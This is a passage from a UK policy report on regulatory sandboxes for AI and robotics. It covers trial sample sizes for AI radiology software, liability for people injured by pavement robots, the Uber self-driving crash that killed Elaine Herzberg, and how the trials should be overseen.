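where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that match the two choices. With rates of 0.01 and 0.015, the first term is about 7.85, the part in square brackets is 0.024675 and the last term is 0.000025. The answer is about 7,700 X-rays read by radiologists and 7,700 read by the software.

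The number depends heavily on how small a difference matters.

| Radiologists miss | Software misses | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | about 770 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 1% | 1.1% | about 163,000 |

In a trial with 500 X-rays in each group, which a start-up might consider large, the radiologists would miss five findings on average and the software seven or eight. Because these numbers are so small, chance would lead the software to miss no more findings than the radiologists in about 29 per cent of such trials, even though its true miss rate is 50 per cent higher. The trial would have only about a one in ten chance of showing a statistically significant difference. If it showed none, the firm could truthfully announce that it had found no significant difference from human readers, and a minister without statistical advice might take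 this as proof of safety.

Real trials would often need more cases than the table suggests, because most X-rays show no serious disease for a reader to miss. If the 1 per cent refers only to X-rays that show disease, and one X-ray in ten does, each group needs about 77,000 X-rays. Three hospitals whose software read a combined 300 a day would take more than eight months to reach that number. Some misses are discovered only when the patient falls ill, perhaps a year later, so an 18-month trial might have to keep counting errors well after the last scan.

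If the software and a radiologist read the same images, the trial can usually use fewer images, because both face the same hard cases. Most of that reduction disappears once the software reads alone.

Medical researchers have a better design, called a non-inferiority trial, in which the firm has to show that its product is not worse than the existing one by more than a margin set in advance. If the margin were half a percentage point and the software were as good as the radiologists, the trial would need about 6,200 cases in each group, not many fewer than a trial looking for a difference would need. When a trial looks for a difference, a firm benefits from testing as little as possible, because a small trial is less likely to find one. In a non-inferiority trial, a small sample leaves too much uncertainty, and the product fails. With 500 cases in each group and five misses on both sides,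 the software's true miss rate could still plausibly be more than a percentage point higher than the radiologists', so the firm would not have shown that it was within the margin.

Pavement robots would be harder to test in this way. Serious injuries are rare, as they were with the scooters, and a few dozen robots in one town might run for years without causing one even if they were quite dangerous. Their supervisors would have to count more frequent events, such as near misses or wheelchair users having to leave the pavement, and check whether these predict injuries.

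### Deciding in advance what counts as success

The e-scooter evaluation lists seven objectives for the trials, including a safe mode of public transport, more alternatives to the private car, and protection for walking and cycling. None has a numerical target. The estimated casualty rate was three times that for pedal cycles, but nobody could say that the trials had failed, because no limit on casualties had been set. The other results were just as hard to judge. In December 2021, 21 per cent of riders would otherwise have gone by car, van or taxi, but 42 per cent would have walked. With seven vague goals, it is nearly always possible to cite progress on one and a need for more data on another.

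Firms can suffer from this as well. The Asan Nanum Foundation, a Korean organisation that supports start-ups, describes a typical case that it put together from interviews with companies. The firm had set its own targets without discussing them with the ministry. When it submitted its results, the ministry asked for more evidence, so the firm extended its trial without financial support and ended up struggling to stay in business. Agreeing at the start on what the trial had to prove would have helped the firm and the ministry, and might also have helped them see that the trial was too small.

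The Royal Statistical Society (2026), which represents statisticians and data scientists, made a similar proposal in its response to DSIT's call for evidence. It wanted the AI Growth Lab to choose projects partly on their commitment to rigorous evaluation. Each applicant would need a concrete plan for measuring success, including the statistical analysis, and would promise to share what it learned. The plan would probably be most useful if officials published it before the trial began, because the firm could not then quietly change the target after seeing the results. It should also include a condition for stopping the trial early, such as a certain number of serious misses.

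The society answered "No" to DSIT's question about a quicker route to permanent change. It argued that a pilot should supply evidence for a change in the law, which should then go through the same scrutiny, consultation and impact assessment as any other. Firms in the Lab have a "vested interest in relaxing regulations", it wrote, and this could bias the results if ministers relied on them alone.

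The point about bias is strong, but better evaluation could answer much of it. If an independent team held the data and analysed them against a threshold set beforehand, the firm's hopes would affect the result much less. The point about scrutiny is harder to answer, because the usual process has left e-scooters in a trial since 2020. The society's rule would be easier to defend if ministers had to start that process on a fixed date. As in the French rules, a trial with good results could then continue for one more year, but only after ministers had put a proposal before Parliament that members could amend. Otherwise the old law would return.

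## Who answers for harm during a trial?

Somebody may get hurt long before a trial ends. Suppose that ministers have made the regulations for pavement robots, so that section 72 of the *Highway Act 1835* and the rules for motor vehicles no longer bind the licensed firms in four towns. In one of them, a 71-year-old woman is leaving a bakery when a robot turns the corner, fails to stop and knocks her over, breaking her hip. She cannot live alone for months, and her daughter gives up work to look after her.

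DSIT promised that people harmed in a trial would keep their rights to redress. The woman could sue the firm for negligence, and one part of consumer law also covers bystanders who bought nothing. The waiver would leave both claims in place but change what she has to prove, and possibly whether anybody has the money to pay her.

### Suing the firm

To win a negligence claim, she must show that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. At present, her lawyer could start by arguing that the robot had no right to be on the pavement. Breaking a road law does not prove negligence in England, but a court can take it into account.

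During the trial the robot is there lawfully, so the argument moves to how well the firm ran it. The firm will produce its licence and show that the robot kept to the speed limit and had an operator on call. Keeping to the licence is not a complete defence, but it is persuasive because officials chose the conditions. The claimant would have to convince a judge that a careful firm would have done more than those officials asked.

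The consumer law claim looks easier because Part I of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes the producer of a defective product liable to anyone it injures, even if the producer was careful. But a producer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have been expected to discover the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. English courts have read this defence narrowly, but a firm in a trial would still be tempted to use it, since the trial is meant to find out what goes wrong.

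### Claims that need no proof of carelessness

Some statutory duties give an injured person a separate claim, called breach of statutory duty, in which showing that the defendant broke the rule is often enough. In *Stark v Post Office* (2000), a postman came off his delivery bicycle when part of the front brake broke. The Post Office had maintained the bicycle properly, and no reasonable inspection would have found the fault. The postman still won, because the regulations required employers to keep work equipment in good repair, with no exception for hidden defects.

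In 2013 Parliament removed the right to bring this kind of claim under most health and safety regulations. The regulations stayed in force, inspectors could still prosecute, and workers could still sue in negligence. A postman who had the same accident today would probably lose. A waiver could weaken the claims of people harmed in a trial in the same way, and ministers could still truthfully say that the right to sue was unaffected.

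Courts allow a claim for breach of a statutory duty only if they find that Parliament meant to give individuals one. For rules about the condition and use of vehicles, they have usually found that it did not. Compulsory motor insurance is an exception. In *Monk v Warbey*, a 1930s case, a car owner who had let an uninsured man drive had to compensate the person the driver injured.

If ministers are right that pavement robots are motor vehicles, the duty to insure may be the one that matters most to the woman with the broken hip. Victims of uninsured drivers can also claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which is funded by the insurance industry. It covers liabilities that the law requires motorists to insure. If the regulations lifted that requirement for robots, the Bureau would have no obvious reason to pay her.

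### A tumour that the software missed

Hospital patients may find it harder to win compensation for a mistake by AI software than for one by a doctor. A radiologist who misses a tumour that any competent colleague would have seen is negligent, however good her record is, and the hospital is liable for her mistake. Software cannot be negligent, so the patient would have to show that somebody was careless in making, choosing or checking it. A hospital that joined a government trial and followed the licence would have a good defence.

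Suppose radiologists in a group of hospitals miss 100 tumours a year, and 30 of those misses are bad enough to count as negligence. The software that replaces them misses only 80, so 20 more patients get a timely diagnosis. But perhaps none of the 80 patients whose tumours it misses can claim compensation, whereas 30 patients could when radiologists read the scans.

The maker might be liable under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but it is unclear whether software sold on its own counts as a "product" under that Act. The EU settled this question for its members in 2024 by including software. One sentence in the X-ray regulations could deal with the problem by making the hospital liable for the software's reading as if a registered radiologist had made it. The cost should be manageable, since a state scheme already pays for negligence in NHS hospitals and the software is supposed to make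 fewer mistakes.

### Suing the people who allowed it

The woman might reasonably blame the officials who let robots onto the pavement, but she would find it difficult to sue them. English courts seldom make a public body pay for failing to stop others from causing harm, unless it created the danger or took on responsibility for the victim. She could argue that the officials helped to create the danger by lifting the ban. Parliament also blocks some of these claims in advance. The FCA, for instance, does not have to pay damages for its regulatory work unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights. A sandbox Act could easily give the AI Growth Lab similar protection.

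She would normally need to prove something close to deliberate abuse of power to win a claim against the minister. If she had died, her family could argue under the Human Rights Act 1998 that the state had failed to keep adequate rules in place to protect life. That claim might reveal what went wrong, but damages under the Act tend to be modest.

### Insurance that outlasts the trial

So the woman depends mostly on the firm, which may be a start-up that closes when the trial ends. The UK government promised in its July pamphlet that "clear responsibilities and protections" would be set out upfront. It did not mention insurance, compensation or liability.

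The obvious remedy would be to require insurance in the licence, but the cover would need to continue after the trial ends. Many business policies pay only for claims made while the policy is running. Someone injured in Britain normally has three years to sue, and for a missed tumour the three years may start only when the patient learns of the mistake. A firm could cancel its policy the day after an 18-month trial, leaving later claims uninsured.

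| What could go wrong | What a licence could require |
|---|---|
| The firm has no money | Insurance for injuries to anybody, including people who are not customers |
| The firm closes before the victim claims | Cover that continues for some years after the trial |
| Only the firm knows what its machine did | Logs and video that the firm must keep and give to the victim |
| The hospital and the software maker blame each other | One named body that pays first and recovers the money from the other later |

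This cover may be expensive for a product with no safety record, and some insurers might refuse it. The government could then provide the cover itself, but taxpayers would be paying for the firm's experiment.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the street. Hers is the best-known death in a trial of this kind. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates such accidents but does not decide who is legally to blame.

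According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 45mph when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact and roughly 100 metres away. The software classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in. The operator was looking down, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39mph.

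The NTSB found that the operator's phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for much of what made that failure fatal. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving without fully replacing them. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage, although people who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention. Its self-driving division had no adequate way to assess risks and lacked staff with a background in safety management.

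The investigators also criticised the victim and the state. Herzberg was walking across the road at night away from a crossing, against Arizona law, and tests found drugs in her blood that can impair judgement. But a test car on a public road is bound to meet people who cross in the wrong place, and Uber's software did not allow for this. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which detected her 4.5 seconds ahead and braked in time.

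### What Arizona asked of Uber

The Arizona governor's 2015 order required only that somebody, inside or outside the car, could direct it if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required firms testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement, but the state had no process for checking these statements. Uber did not have to submit one because it had a person in each car. The NTSB listed the transport department's "insufficient oversight" among the factors that contributed to the crash.

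Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, but the rules stayed the same, so when the NTSB reported in November 2019, another firm could still have tested there exactly as Uber had. The board recommended that Arizona require firms to submit an application with a plan for managing risk, and have experts review each application before granting a permit.

Pennsylvania's transport department issued guidance four months after the crash, and officials told the investigators that the crash had strongly influenced it. Under the guidance, a firm that wants to test above 25mph needs two people in the car, or one with extra training. Applying for approval was voluntary, but all six firms testing in the state applied, and the department asked each for more information before approving it. Uber resumed testing there in December 2018 on a one-mile loop, at up to 25mph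 and with two people in the car. The NTSB cautioned that nobody had studied whether states with stricter rules were safer.

Arizona did not waive a safety law for Uber. The ordinary traffic laws applied to the car, but they gave Herzberg little protection because they depend on the driver paying attention. The sandbox that UK ministers describe, with licences and supervisors, would be much stricter, but it would also rely on a human as the fallback. A named doctor who answers for thousands of scans would, much like Uber's operator, be alone in supervising a system that is nearly always right.

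### Who paid for it

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days, on undisclosed terms (Vanian 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). A large company with a reputation to protect can do that, but a start-up might not be able to.

Relatives also claimed $10 million from the state, arguing that the governor's loose rules had made the roads unsafe (Phoenix New Times, *$10M Claim Blames Ducey, State for Uber Self-Driving Crash That Killed Woman*). Before the crash, his chief of staff had told the Phoenix New Times that the state would probably not be liable for such a death. A separate $10 million claim blamed the city of Tempe for a brick path on the central reservation that seemed to invite people to cross (Insurance Journal, *Relatives of Woman Killed in Arizona Uber Crash File $10M Claim*, 2019). There seems to be no public record of either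 claim succeeding. Federal law keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages, so the family could not have relied on the agency's findings in court. English courts, by contrast, have accepted an official air accident report as evidence in a civil claim.

Only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced a criminal charge, which was negligent homicide. The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to another county. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that Vasquez took a plea to that lesser charge in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the judge that, with one person in the car, "it was not a question of if but when".

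British prosecutors could charge a company with corporate manslaughter if a gross failure in how its senior managers ran it caused a death. They have rarely used the offence against large companies. The offence would not cover a minister who approved a trial, because the law excludes public bodies' decisions on matters of public policy.

### Supervisors who also want growth

If the courts are unlikely to punish a careless supervisor, the supervisor's other incentives matter more, and the Regulating for Growth Bill would change those too. Since 2017 many UK regulators have had a duty to "have regard" to economic growth, according to the National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026), and departments already send them policy steers. The Prime Minister's Office wants the Bill to give a list of leading regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive, a "clear, statutory mandate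 to prioritise growth" without undermining their core functions. These regulators would have to report on the mandate, and ministers' steers would have a basis in law.

Suppose a safety regulator leads the robot sandbox, and its inspectors want to pause the trial after three near misses. The firm complains that it will lose its next round of investment if the trial is paused. The law would still put safety first, so an obvious danger should end the trial. But near misses are ambiguous, and a growth duty is most likely to affect decisions that could reasonably go either way.

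Chris Carr doubts that the growth duty will have much effect. Writing for Long Finance, he recalls a government study in which an attempt to count Natural England's duties was abandoned at 400. Former heads of the water and energy regulators told him they had so many duties that they could do whatever they liked, because one duty or another would always justify it. He may be right that regulators will carry on as before. But by his own account, a stronger growth duty would also give a regulator a better justification for approving a doubtful trial if it wanted to.

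Steers from ministers could even help regulators. City AM reported that the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee found it unclear what supporting growth means for regulators with other duties, such as safety. Gareth Davies, who heads the National Audit Office, wants the Treasury and the business department to explain how regulation can both support growth and manage risk, so that departments can tell regulators how much risk to accept. If ministers had to publish such a steer, Parliament and the public could read it and object. Private pressure is harder to resist. In 2025 Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, tried to arrange a meeting between bank supervisors and Revolut, a financial technology firm that wanted a full licence. The Governor of the Bank of England reportedly blocked it over concerns about political interference. The head of a Lab inside a government department would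 find it much harder to refuse a minister.

Ministers can reasonably reply that a joint Lab could combine expertise in hospitals, medical devices and AI that no single regulator has. Ministers also answer to Parliament, where MPs can demand to know why a trial went wrong, whereas few voters could name the head of a regulator. A minister whose trial kills somebody will suffer for it, and so has a reason to be cautious. This accountability works best for harms that make the news. A drop in accuracy that delays a dozen cancer diagnoses might never come to the minister's attention, let alone an MP's.

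### Independence or expertise

Two responses to DSIT's call for evidence disagreed on who should run the Lab. BCS, the professional body for people who work in IT, preferred central government, with staff on loan from the regulators (Penketh 2026, *BCS' response to the AI Growth Lab consultation*). It argued that government can bring regulators together and negotiate access to computing power that small firms could not afford. BCS thought an independent institute would have less expertise and less transparent costs.

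William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, wanted the AI Growth Lab to be independent of government. He oversees how the police use technologies such as facial recognition, and the government is sometimes on the other side of disputes about that use. In *The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's response to the AI Growth Lab* (Webster, 2026), he also warned against letting individual regulators capture the Lab.

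Webster and BCS both wanted a statutory oversight committee whose work the public could see. Webster asked for public audits and regular reports to Parliament. BCS proposed decision logs that auditors could check and a public register showing each pilot's scope, safeguards and main findings. The register would leave out test details that might reveal security weaknesses or let firms cheat. It would directly help someone injured in a trial if it also named the firm's insurer.

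Neither response relied much on Parliament during a trial. Webster thought detailed scrutiny might burden Parliament, and BCS wanted to involve it only when ministers proposed a permanent change. The Lords committees would be very unlikely to accept such a limited role for Parliament if the power could waive Acts. BCS's position makes more sense for the waivers it had in mind, which would be "procedural and reversible", such as longer deadlines for notifying a regulator. It said that rules protecting human safety must stay in force, and it opposed a faster route to permanent change.

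BCS would fill the committee with sector regulators and independent experts. If the regulators also lead the pilots, some members would be judging their colleagues' work, so the independent members should probably have a majority. A body that had no part in approving the trial should investigate serious accidents. The NTSB could criticise Arizona freely because it had not approved Uber's tests. Britain has separate investigators for aircraft, trains and ships, and a sandbox Act could appoint one for trials. The firm would have to report every injury and serious near miss to both the investigators and its supervisor within days.

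### Objecting before anyone is hurt

In a judicial review, judges can quash regulations that go beyond the minister's power, breach human rights or were made without a step that the Act requires. They do not decide whether the trial was a good idea. A claimant normally has to act promptly and within three months, so if the robot hits the woman in the tenth month, she is probably too late to challenge the regulations directly. A disability charity could challenge them in time if it heard about the plan, had the money and could show a legal mistake.

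On 7 September 2026 HM Treasury announced limits on legal challenges to nationally important infrastructure, which do not seem to affect sandboxes. Ministers were also told that day that public consultations "are not always required". This could affect sandboxes, although departments are still supposed to find other ways to hear from the public and experts.

The instruction is correct in law, since ministers have no general duty to consult. The duty usually comes from an Act, a promise or a settled practice. Where it exists, courts require ministers to tell people about the plan while it can still change, and to give them enough information and time to respond. Courts can quash regulations if this doesn't happen. If the sandbox Act contains no duty to consult, people lose the chance to comment and, in most cases, the chance to challenge the lack of consultation in court.

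Other ways of hearing from people might sometimes work better than a formal consultation. Trade associations are good at answering long questionnaires, but a wheelchair user who has never heard of DSIT is unlikely to answer one. An official might learn more by spending a morning on the proposed route with a few disabled residents. But the minister would choose whom to ask, and a court could do little about a bad choice.

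### People who never agreed to take part

Hospitals could ask X-ray patients for consent and let them choose a radiologist over the software, though a patient who faces a six-week wait for the radiologist may not feel that she has much choice. Nobody can ask every pedestrian for consent. The problem is worse with police use of live facial recognition, which Webster suggested as a candidate for the Lab, because the camera scans everyone who walks past and people can avoid the trial only by staying off the street.

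Medicine has dealt with a similar problem. British law lets doctors enrol unconscious emergency patients in some drug trials without prior consent when treatment can't wait, but only if an ethics committee has approved this. The committee does not consent for the patient, but it can refuse, and it does not work for the company. A sandbox could protect bystanders in a similar way, perhaps by giving its oversight committee a veto, along with a vote by the local council and clear markings on the robots. The case for robot trials is somewhat weaker, though, because the unconscious patient may benefit from the drug, while a passer-by gets nothing from the delivery of someone else's groceries.

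Britain's drug industry has long had guidelines under which companies pay volunteers injured by a trial medicine, whether or not anyone was negligent. Those volunteers read an information sheet and signed a form. Someone injured by a pavement robot during a trial has signed nothing, so they have a good case for compensation on the same terms. A licence for the robots could require firms to provide it. If injuries are as rare as the firms expect, this would cost them very little.
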